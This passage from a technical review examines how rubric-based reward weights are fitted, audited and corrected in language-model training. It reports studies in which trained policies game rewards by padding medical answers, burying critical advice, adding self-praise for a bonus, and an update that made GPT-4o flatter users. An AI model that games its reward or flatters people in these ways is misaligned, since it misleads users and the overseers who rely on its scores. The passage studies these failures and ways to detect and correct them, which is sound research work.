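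The effect was smaller in science, where the policy trained with the stronger judge won 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric, much closer to even. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, and no doctors judged the pairs. They describe the link between the weight on containment and the drop in quality as a correlation because they didn't change the rubrics and retrain.

### Easy points in place of the critical one

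*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal and then changed how the rubric worked. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with an ordinary weighted sum, and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own criteria, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run that tracked progress, most of the fall happened in the first 50 of 300 steps.

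The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another answer, the instruction to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters.

A weighted sum can favor learning a less important criterion first, even if its weights are exactly what the designers intended. If $p_k$ is the chance that an answer meets criterion $k$, the expected total is $\sum_k w_k p_k$. Suppose a stretch of training could raise either the chance of accuracy from 60% to 70% or the chance of adequate caveats from 30% to 90%. With weights of 5 for accuracy and 3 for caveats, the policy raises its expected total by 1.8 if it learns the caveats and by only 0.5 if it improves accuracy, although accuracy is more important.

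Comparing responses within a group makes this worse for hard criteria. The study's policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and GRPO trained it on the differences between their scores. If the policy has a 2% chance of making a difficult diagnosis, all eight responses miss it 85% of the time. They then get the same score on that criterion, so the policy can't learn from it, whatever its weight.

The researchers also measured the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. The table shows the average change in reward, in points out of 100.

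| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the key advice lowers the score by no more than a paraphrase ordinarily changes it, and naming one extra item raises the score by more than the deletion lowers it. This is the most direct evidence that meeting easy criteria can compensate for failing a critical one.

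In the study's one test of better weights, the researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalised needless tests. If the original weights were equal, this would have raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight from about 14% to 38%. Appropriateness still ended at 25.3, no better than before. A plausible reason is that most of the critical criteria only require the advice to be present, so an answer that buries it still passes. A larger change to the weights might have worked.

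Other simple explanations accounted for little more of the loss in appropriateness. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. A strong KL penalty preserved appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning much. Scoring groups of criteria together, with the wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss, so the way the criteria are combined is clearly part of the cause, but not all of it. The training judge also made more mistakes. After training, a judge from the same family passed the model's answer while the study's main judge failed it on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training.

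The reversal doesn't happen in every kind of task. In a comparison across four areas, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Perhaps writers can work extra material into a story, whereas extra medical advice tends to hide what the patient needs.

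### Adding a known error to the reward

It is hard to study exploitation when nobody knows exactly what is wrong with the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding the error themselves, in a setup they call CHERRL. One judge scores the response against the rubric. Another checks for a single irrelevant feature, and the reward is

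$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases that bless the user, praise for the response itself, and a fixed output format.

Wang and colleagues present this as a simulation of judge bias, but it also models a spurious weight well. It amounts to an extra criterion whose weight is 0.5 but should be 0. The bonus is large, since they count a rubric score above 0.5 as success on the task.

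They trained Qwen3-4B separately with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced them there. The scores below are from a test of the same kind of task.

| Training reward | Following instructions | HealthBench |
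|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

The harm ranges from losing part of the benefit of training to ending well below the starting point. Self-praise did the most damage, lowering the HealthBench score by 11.3 points compared with training on the rubric alone. The harm did not always show up on general tests. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, several of the affected policies scored about as well as the others.

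Exploitation took between 68 and 478 steps to appear. Wang and colleagues explain this variation by how often the feature and good answers occurred together in the first 60 steps, which they measure with an odds ratio. The ratio is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers. On VerInstruct, the ratios were 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53, and exploitation began at steps 116, 301 and 478, respectively. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57, and exploitation began at steps 68, 91 and 460. When a feature tends to accompany good answers, the policy produces more of it as it learns to answer well, so it starts receiving the bonus sooner.

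Six runs can't establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for fitted weights. Spurious weights go to features that accompany good answers in the preference data. If those features also accompany good answers early in the policy's training, the features most likely to get spurious weights are the ones the policy would exploit first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case outside the laboratory involved weights on whole reward signals rather than on rubric criteria. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

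In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the effect.

Adding a feedback reward can make training favor flattery even if the main reward is unchanged and penalizes it. As an invented example, suppose the main reward subtracts 0.3 for flattery and the feedback reward adds 0.5, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The total effect of flattery on the reward is then $-0.3 + 0.5\lambda$, which is positive when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6. The feedback reward can be useful at a weight of 0.4, because a thumbs-down often does indicate a bad answer, but at 0.8 it can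 train the assistant to flatter.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The trial, much like the new reward, measured whether users liked the answers, so it could hardly have exposed the problem.

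OpenAI didn't publish the weights, and its account doesn't specify whether the balance between the rewards was fitted to data or chosen by hand. OpenAI also didn't test each change separately, and it mentions new uses of memory and fresher data as possible contributors.

### How much of this concerns fitted weights

Very little of the evidence on exploitation comes from weights fitted to preferences.

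| Study | Where the weights came from | How the reward was used |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Generated with the rubrics | Training on the policy's own responses |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Generated with the rubrics, then changed by hand in one test | Training on the policy's own responses |
| Wang and colleagues | Bonus chosen by the researchers | Training on the policy's own responses |
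| Mu and colleagues | Fitted to rankings derived from written rules | Training on the policy's own responses |
| Go and colleagues | Fitted to human choices | Best-of-N selection |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Fitted to language models' rankings | Selection from fixed pools of responses |

Mu and colleagues' work at OpenAI comes closest to an on-policy test, in which the policy keeps writing new responses as it learns. Their fitted weights worked well. But rankings derived from rules are unlikely to contain spurious preferences, and the researchers didn't compare the fitted weights with deliberately wrong ones.

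No published study seems to have fitted weights to human preferences, trained a policy with them, and checked whether the policy exploited errors in the weights. Of the 19 methods listed in Shan and Shao's survey, only Rubric-ARM learns how to combine its criteria, and it may do so in a way quite different from fitting fixed weights to people's choices.

Fitted rubrics may hold up better than neural reward models. Go and colleagues' fitted weights stayed close to the known reward even under strong selection, while a newly trained neural model did not. Zhang and colleagues report that rubric-based rewards substantially reduced over-optimisation in their training runs. They argue that a rubric can learn from stronger models' responses without picking up irrelevant quirks in their writing.

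Best-of-N selection is a gentler test than training, however, because it can only pick from answers the model already writes. With $N = 256$, an answer that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts is among the candidates in only about 2.5% of selections. A policy in training can start from one such answer and make it more common with every update. In CHERRL, one misplaced bonus was enough to cause this, so it doesn't take a large network full of errors.

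## Checking fitted weights before they are used

Before training a policy, developers usually count how often the fitted reward picks the preferred response in pairs that they left out of the fit. This takes much less compute than training a policy and then discovering that a weight is wrong. High accuracy on these held-out pairs shows that the weights predict choices, but quite different weights can make nearly the same predictions.

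### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Suppose raters of the medical assistant care only about accuracy, which has a weight of 2.2. In each pair, exactly one answer is accurate and exactly one has citations, and in 98% of pairs the accurate answer is also the one with citations. The table compares two sets of weights that a fit might produce.

| | Accuracy 2.0, citations 0.2 | Accuracy 0.2, citations 2.0 |
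|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on held-out pairs | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Reward for an accurate answer without citations | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Reward for a wrong answer with citations | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain from raising accuracy from 60% to 70% of answers | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gain from raising citations from 50% to 100% of answers | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On 500 held-out pairs, the two sets of weights give different rankings for only ten, and the gap between their scores is barely larger than the standard error of either score. But a policy in training can produce answers unlike those in the data. Under the second set of weights, adding citations everywhere increases its reward 50 times as much as improving its accuracy does.

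Dawes's case for equal weights also implies that accuracy is weak evidence of which weights are right. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general conditions, equal weights lose almost no accuracy on the original sample.

Waller, in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, shows that with three or more predictors, infinitely many alternative sets of weights fit equally well, all slightly worse than the best fit. He calls these interchangeable weights fungible. They can differ so much because some large changes in the weights have little effect on the predictions. Suppose two standardised criteria have score differences with a correlation of 0.9. Adding 0.5 to both weights changes the predicted reward gaps by a standard deviation of 0.97, but moving 0.5 from one weight to the other changes them by only 0.22, so the data only weakly constrain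 how the weight is split between the two criteria.

*Fungible weights in logistic regression* (Jones, 2013) extended the idea to the kind of fit used for preference pairs. A free program by Jones and Waller, *fungibleL*, takes a fitted logistic model and reports the lowest and highest value each weight can have for a chosen loss of fit. Unlike a standard error, this range doesn't shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. If the range for the citations weight runs from −0.5 to 2, we can't conclude much from a fitted value of 0.8.

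There is also direct evidence on how well accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten neural reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and optimised policies for the other nine. They measured success as

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

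where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised for the imperfect reward and $\pi^*$ is the one optimised for the true reward. A value of 0.6 means that the policy achieved 60% of the gain it could have had.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Accuracy may be a worse guide when the labels contain spurious preferences, because these do more harm than random label errors.

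*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. Policies did significantly worse when they and the reward model came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a likely reason, which is that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, and these may look nothing like the benchmark's. All these results concern neural reward models, but a rubric's held-out pairs can differ just as much from the responses its policy will write.

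### Comparing the fit with the intended weights

The designers should next read the fitted weights, since being able to do so is the main advantage of a rubric. Before they do, they should write down the weights they intended, because it's easy to justify a number after seeing it. They then need to put both sets on the same scale, for example by multiplying each weight by its criterion's standard deviation and dividing the results by the sum of their absolute values. The division removes the effect of how consistently the raters chose.

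The first check is the sign of each weight. A clearly positive weight on a fault, like the one on sycophancy in Gemma's fit, needs an explanation. Differences in size between fitted and intended weights matter most where they change the order of two criteria, or where a criterion that is easy to satisfy, such as length, gets several times its intended weight.

This check catches errors that are visible in the list of weights. It misses criteria that both lists omit and weights that look right for the wrong reason. For example, if the judge mistakes confidence for accuracy, a large weight on accuracy will still pass the check.

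The intended weights may be wrong too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional tasks and command-line tasks. A panel of five then voted on whether each criterion was essential. The panel members were not people but GPT-5.5 playing five experts suited to the task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic. If $n_k$ of the five vote that criterion $k$ is essential, its content validity ratio is

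$$\mathrm{CVR}_k = \frac{n_k - 2.5}{2.5}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Aich and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between these ratios and the absolute sizes of the weights within each rubric. It averaged only 0.195, and in 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score it was negative, so the less essential criteria tended to have the larger weights. In the other 12 rubrics, every criterion got the same number of votes, which leaves nothing to correlate.

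The low average correlation is more convincing than the ten negative correlations. Deleting half of each rubric's criteria removed 7.3 on average, so a typical rubric has about 15. Rank correlations over 15 items vary by chance with a standard deviation of roughly 0.27, so we'd expect about 11 of the 48 to be negative even if every rubric's weights followed the panel's view equally weakly. Where the weights and the panel disagree, the mistake may be GPT-5.5's.

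Two other statistics measure the size of the problem. Core weight share is the fraction of the total weight on criteria that most of the panel calls essential, and it averaged 0.835. Failure score retention is the highest score a response can get if it fails one essential criterion and meets every other criterion in the rubric. In our medical rubric, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that lacks only caveats scores 0.7 and one that fails only on accuracy scores 0.5, so the statistic is 0.7 if those are the two essential criteria. The human rubrics averaged 0.95, but a rubric with 20 equally weighted essential criteria would also have a value of 0.95, so a high value may only mean that the rubric is long.

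Aich and colleagues also deliberately moved weight from essential criteria to the others. The smallest shift lowered the average rank correlation from 0.19 to −0.52, and larger shifts hardly changed it further. Core weight share fell steadily, from 0.72 to 0.47, 0.25 and 0.08. Rank correlation is therefore good for detecting a reversed order, and core weight share for measuring how much weight is misplaced. Of 17 other quality measures, 16 didn't change, mostly because they depend only on the criteria's wording.

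The same statistics work on fitted weights. Votes from physicians would be better than votes from five versions of one language model, and they would be easy to collect because each vote is a yes or a no.

### Refitting on resampled data and on subsets

Resampling shows how much the weights depend on which pairs are in the dataset. In the usual method, the bootstrap, developers draw a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with some pairs appearing more than once and others not at all, and fit the weights again. After a thousand repeats, they can count how often a weight changes sign or two criteria swap places when ranked by weight. They should sample raters instead of single pairs, including all of a rater's pairs each time that rater is drawn, because each rater's choices are correlated.

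It also helps to check how the weights vary together. If one criterion's weight is high whenever another's is low, the two criteria overlap, and only the sum of their weights deserves much trust.

But resampling can't detect an error that runs through the whole dataset. In the earlier example, raters cared only about accuracy, with a weight of 2, and the rubric scored only detail. Suppose the responses come from two models, and the detailed answer is the accurate one in 80% of 500 pairs from the first model and 60% of 500 pairs from the second.

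| Pairs used | Fitted weight on detail | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| First model's 500 | 0.99 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| Second model's 500 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.48 |

Resampling all the pairs would suggest a stable weight of about 0.6 for detail, although the true weight is 0. Splitting the pairs by response source exposes the error because the two halves give different weights. The same raters judged both halves, so a real preference for detail should produce similar weights. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out more generally that a fitted reward depends on the policy that wrote the compared responses, even with unlimited data.

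Developers can split the data by topic and by rater in the same way, but those results are harder to interpret. The weight on caveats, for example, should differ between medical questions and poems. One group of raters may have larger weights on every criterion because they chose more consistently, so ratios of weights are safer to compare than raw weights. With 20 criteria and ten subsets, about ten of the 200 weights will fall outside a 95% interval by chance. Splitting also won't expose a spurious weight if the same correlation holds in every subset. If detail accompanied accuracy 80% of the time for both models, both halves would give 0.99.

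Another useful subset contains the pairs in which a suspected shortcut favors the response that people rejected. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from public votes on chatbot responses. It keeps pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward that relies on length will do badly on these pairs. The weights should not be refitted on such a subset, because the longer response always loses by construction. The fit would give length a weight of minus infinity, even if raters usually like long answers.

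### Edited pairs as a test

Tests on subsets are limited to existing responses. A more direct test is to edit one feature of a response, leave the rest alone, and measure how much the reward changes. But a language model asked to change one feature usually changes others too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, and estimated how much the opening vowel affected a neural reward model's scores. The true effect should be about zero. In one example, a review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

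Their solution is the double rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues later used. If $y'$ is the response with the feature removed and $y''$ is $y'$ with the feature put back, the estimated effect is

$$R(y'') - R(y')$$

Both versions have lost their typos. In this example, $y''$ also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is 0. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages became less accurate, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

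The method is certain to work only if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and don't change how much the feature itself matters. Length may break the first condition, because lengthening an answer tends to add new claims, and shortening it may remove different ones. Reber and colleagues also note that adding a feature can have a larger or smaller effect than removing it, so the test should match the change a policy is likely to make.

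The edits themselves are worth checking. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, rejects any edit that changes too many words, and for mathematics and code it requires the edit to keep every number. When no edit passes, it records a sensitivity of zero, but "untested" would be a better entry for an audit. Some features are hard to separate. In an example from *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, an edit aimed at one suspicious pattern also removed three others.

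The change in reward is hard to interpret until we compare it with people's judgments of the same edited pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward is in log-odds, so we can convert the change into a predicted choice rate. In the earlier example, adding a compliment raised the fitted reward by 0.32, which predicts that people will choose the version with the compliment $\sigma(0.32)$ = 58% of the time. If they choose it about half the time, the extra reward reflects misplaced credit, and if they choose it about 58% of the time, it reflects an unwanted taste. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, too large to tell 58% from 50%. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 600 pairs.

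Bharadwaj and colleagues compare reward models with people using two measures. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the version with more of a feature gets the higher reward or, for people, is preferred. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the reward ranks the two versions differently from the majority of three people. Skew rates can match even when the miscalibration rate is high. If the reward and people each rank the version with more of the feature higher in half the pairs, but the two sets of rankings are unrelated, the skew rates are equal and the rankings still differ on half the pairs. But when people are indifferent to a feature, the majority of three is close to a coin toss, so any reward will differ from it on about half the pairs. Skew rates are therefore the better comparison for features that people don't care about.

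### Finding features that nobody listed

Editing responses tests only the features that someone thought to edit. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find others by generating possible explanations for a neural reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses. It then edits the responses to test each explanation and discards those that fail. Six possible biases remained. The sample is small, but six specific candidates are enough to start further testing.

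OpenAI has a more ambitious method called ARGO, which searches for a written rubric that reproduces a neural reward model's choices. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, train a language model to write the rubrics. At each step it proposes several, a fixed judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics that bring the judge closest to the reward model. The results of earlier attempts go back into the prompt. The search minimises

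$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}},\ p_{\text{judge}}\big)\big]$$

where $p_{\text{RM}}$ and $p_{\text{judge}}$ are the probabilities that the reward model and the judge give to the first response. This penalises disagreement by how much it matters. If the reward model says 55% and the judge says 45%, they pick different winners, but the penalty is only 0.02. If they say 90% and 60%, they agree on the winner and the penalty is 0.23.

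Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models for two groups of raters, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for ordinary users ranked relevance and concrete output above accuracy, and described concrete output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and confirming it in a confident tone. The experts' rubric favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented details. Part of the difference may arise because the two groups judged different prompts and responses. A third reward model, for web page design, preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work.

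For ordinary users, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs. Some of the misses are probably near-ties, but a rubric that picks a different winner in a quarter of cases could easily leave out an important bias. Rubrics trained on the raters' own choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. If they scored both kinds of rubric against the reward model, as in their main results, the rubrics trained on its preferences also had a built-in advantage.

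Even a rubric with perfect agreement might explain the preferences incorrectly, as the two sets of weights for accuracy and citations did. ARGO's descriptions are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test with edited pairs. They can reveal a criterion missing from a fitted rubric, which reading the weights can't do.

ARGO is less useful for checking the weights. In the experts' case, the early rubrics relied on caps, such as a maximum score for any answer that ignored an instruction. Later ones had explicit weights, including 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. The last and most accurate rubrics dropped most of the weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

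### Reading the responses that score highest

The remaining check doesn't require a list of features. The developers use the policy they intend to train to sample many responses to each of a few hundred prompts, then read the ones with the highest fitted reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 is about 2.8. These responses are much closer to what training will produce than a random pair is.

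People should then compare the top responses with middling ones, without seeing the scores or the rubric. Wen and colleagues' results support this choice of pairs, because accuracy predicted the outcome of PPO best when the test pairs matched a highly ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-N selection, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. More responses per prompt also made accuracy a better predictor, even with the same annotation budget.

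The choice of prompts also matters, because easy questions can hide bad weights. Suppose the weights are again 0.2 for accuracy and 2.0 for citations, and the policy adds citations to half its answers at random. On easy questions, where the policy is accurate 60% of the time, at least one of 16 answers is almost certain to be both accurate and cited, so that answer wins and the weights look fine. On questions where the policy is accurate only 2% of the time, the winner is accurate in 15% of cases, compared with 28% if the two weights are swapped. The other winners are mostly wrong answers with citations, and a doctor who reads a few dozen of them should notice.

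Small errors in the weights are harder to notice. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 2 and detail is wrongly given a weight of 0.6, and their scores are independent with equal spread. The highest-scoring of 256 answers will then be about 2.7 standard deviations above average on accuracy and 0.8 on detail. Most readers would think the answers had improved. Training on these weights can increase detail much more than this selection does.

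A few short training runs of increasing strength cover some of that gap. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained several policies against an early neural reward model, optimising each policy harder than the last, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation eventually made them worse, so checking only the lightly trained policies would have missed this decline.

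## Constraining and correcting the weights

Suppose the checks show that the medical assistant's fitted reward gives compliments a weight of 0.5, and the designers want that weight to be zero. They can constrain the weight to zero during the fit, overwrite it with zero afterward, or leave it alone and make it harder for training to exploit. These options have different effects. For example, constraining one weight usually changes the others too, while overwriting it leaves them unchanged.

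### Constraining the signs

The mildest constraint fixes only the sign of each weight. Gaebler and colleagues fitted a second version of their reward in which desirable behaviours couldn't get a negative weight and undesirable ones couldn't get a positive weight, leaving only the two criteria for political arguments unconstrained. The rankings still determined the sizes of the weights, and the experiments gave much the same results. Sign constraints are practical for a long rubric because designers can decide whether each of 89 behaviours is good or bad much more easily than they can assign each one a number.

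When an unconstrained fit would give a fault a positive weight, the constrained fit normally sets that weight to zero. The other weights are then the same as if the criterion had been left out. In Gemma's case, the constraint would remove the visible reward for sycophancy, but the weights on related criteria, perhaps warmth or encouragement, could rise to account for the rankings that sycophancy had helped to predict. The reward might still favour flattering answers, and nobody could tell from the list of weights.

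A sign constraint also can't stop a harmless criterion from getting too much weight. Detail is usually a merit, so the constraint allows any positive weight on it. In the earlier example with limited effort, accuracy had a weight of 2 and took four times as much effort as detail, so training did not improve accuracy once the weight on detail passed 0.5. A ceiling on detail's weight, such as a fifth of accuracy's weight, would prevent this. The fit remains easy to compute, but to choose the ceiling, the designers need to know roughly what the weight should be and how easily the policy can add detail.

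### Shrinking towards the intended weights

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a softer option, a penalty that pulls each weight towards a chosen starting value. Suppose the intended weight on compliments is zero, but answers with a compliment win 62% of the pairs that differ only in that respect. With a penalty of strength $\mu = 25$, the fitted weight is 0.25 after 100 pairs, 0.45 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 10,000. Without a penalty, it would be 0.50 in all three cases.

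So the penalty mainly protects against sampling error, and it has little effect when the dataset is large. To resist a preference that most raters share, the designers would have to strengthen the penalty as the dataset grows. Setting $\mu$ to a quarter of the number of pairs keeps the weight at 0.25 for any number of pairs, but it means deciding in advance to discount the raters' liking for compliments by half.

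The intended weights also need the right scale. In a Bradley–Terry model, a weight of 5 on accuracy means raters prefer the accurate answer 99.3% of the time, but few raters are that consistent. Designers who endorse weights of 5, 3 and 2 usually mean only the ratios. The fit should therefore pull the weights towards $5c$, $3c$ and $2c$, and estimate the multiplier $c$ from the data.

### Keeping a nuisance in the fit

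A nuisance criterion measures something that affects people's choices but shouldn't earn reward, such as length. Including length in the fit and setting its weight to zero afterwards is better than deleting it from the rubric beforehand, because without it the fit attributes its effect to correlated criteria. The same thing happens whenever a rubric omits something that raters care about.

Suppose people's ratings go up by 0.5 per standard deviation of detail and by 0.8 per standard deviation of length, and the two have a correlation of 0.7. A linear regression on a large dataset gives these weights:

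| Treatment of length | Weight on detail | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the fit | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Deleted before the fit | 1.06 | – |
| Included, then set to zero | 0.50 | 0 |

Deleting length before fitting the weights raises the weight on detail from 0.5 to 1.06, because the fit adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 that belongs to length. A policy trained on that reward gets about twice as much reward for adding detail as it should, and its answers will probably still get longer.

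In 2024, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, introduced a correction of this kind called style control. The leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry fit to estimate a strength for each model. Style control adds variables to this fit for the differences between the two answers in length and in formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style.

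Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a result that supports zeroing the weight afterwards. Take any reward, regress it on a list of features, and subtract the part due to one of them:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the feature, such as length, and $g_i$ is its coefficient. Repeating the regression on the same data now gives a coefficient of zero on $\phi_i$ and leaves the others unchanged. If a rubric includes length as a criterion, this is the same as setting the weight on length to zero.

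The method has limits even on the original data. Length can still raise the reward through other criteria if the judge gives padded answers higher marks for detail. And if the judge measures accuracy poorly, some of length's fitted weight reflects accuracy, so removing it discards useful information.

### Overwriting a weight

To correct for sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues manually made its weight in the reward more negative and left every other weight unchanged. They used the new reward to pick the best response to each prompt from a fixed pool, then trained the model to imitate those responses.

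To measure the result, the researchers had the trained model rate the same text from 1 to 5 twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The framing gap is the average difference between the two ratings. If the model gives a poem a 4 when the user likes it and a 2 when the user doesn't, the gap for that poem is 2. The researchers trained the model on poems and mathematical solutions, and used written arguments only for testing.

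Stronger penalties substantially reduced the framing gap in all three models for arguments, poems and mathematics. At the stronger settings, the gaps were smaller than those of the existing models that Gaebler and colleagues tested for comparison. This is good evidence because the outcome is the model's own rating, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as sycophantic. But a model that gave every text a 3 would have no gap, so a small gap doesn't prove that the ratings are good.

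Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained even under large penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of this to imprecise grading. When the penalty is very large, nearly every pick depends on the sycophancy score, and sometimes the more sycophantic response gets the lower score by mistake. A bigger penalty can't correct these errors, but averaging several gradings would help.

The researchers also tested whether changing one weight affects other behaviour. Using 2,000 questions on 25 political topics, they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. All three models became more conservative, including on topics left out of training, while the harmfulness of their answers to other prompts stayed fairly stable. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, and made some of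 them more liberal. The changes were therefore mostly confined to the intended behaviour, at least when the researchers picked responses from fixed pools.

### Biases that a rubric has no criterion for

Sycophancy had its own criterion, so the designers could see the problem and change the weight. A rubric can also keep a bias out of the reward by having no criterion that expresses it. One criterion in Gaebler and colleagues' rubric records whether a response treats comparable people differently, but not which group benefits. Its weight can therefore penalise discrimination but can't directly reward stereotypes.

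They tested this protection with job recommendations. The model chose between an occupation held mostly by women and one held mostly by men, for a person whose apparent gender varied while everything else stayed the same. The researchers flipped a growing share of the preference labels that went against the stereotype, then fitted both neural reward models and rubric weights to the altered labels.

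As the labels became more biased, GPT-OSS models trained with the neural rewards recommended stereotypical jobs much more often, while those trained with the rubric rewards barely changed. The neural rewards also made the models' film recommendations more stereotypical, although all the training had been about jobs. Gemma and Qwen gave similar results. Sign constraints made little difference, which suggests that the choice of criteria protected the rubric-trained models.

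This test favoured rubrics because none of the criteria directly measured the feature behind the bias. Preferences for length and flattery are harder to keep out, because they can raise scores on ordinary criteria such as detail and friendliness.

Isley and colleagues found similar protection in a study of university admissions, where they added a known bias to the scores of real applicants. They worked with admissions staff to develop 396 measures, such as the clarity of an essay, the strength of a recommendation and the grade in a particular course. The measures left out gender. Language models scored every application on them. The researchers compared a model fitted to these measures with one fitted mainly to text embeddings, and admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores.

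With the largest bias, which raised men's scores by 2.5 points on average and lowered women's by as much, the embedding model admitted almost no women. The rubric model admitted a stable share of women, and changing an applicant's apparent gender had almost no effect on its predictions. Removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender before computing the embeddings was less reliable. Given the redacted embeddings of one man and one woman, a model could still distinguish the man's from the woman's 81% of the time.

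The embedding model predicted the biased scores better, while the rubric model predicted the original scores better. Anyone who chose between them by accuracy on held-out labels would have picked the worse model, because those labels contained the same bias.

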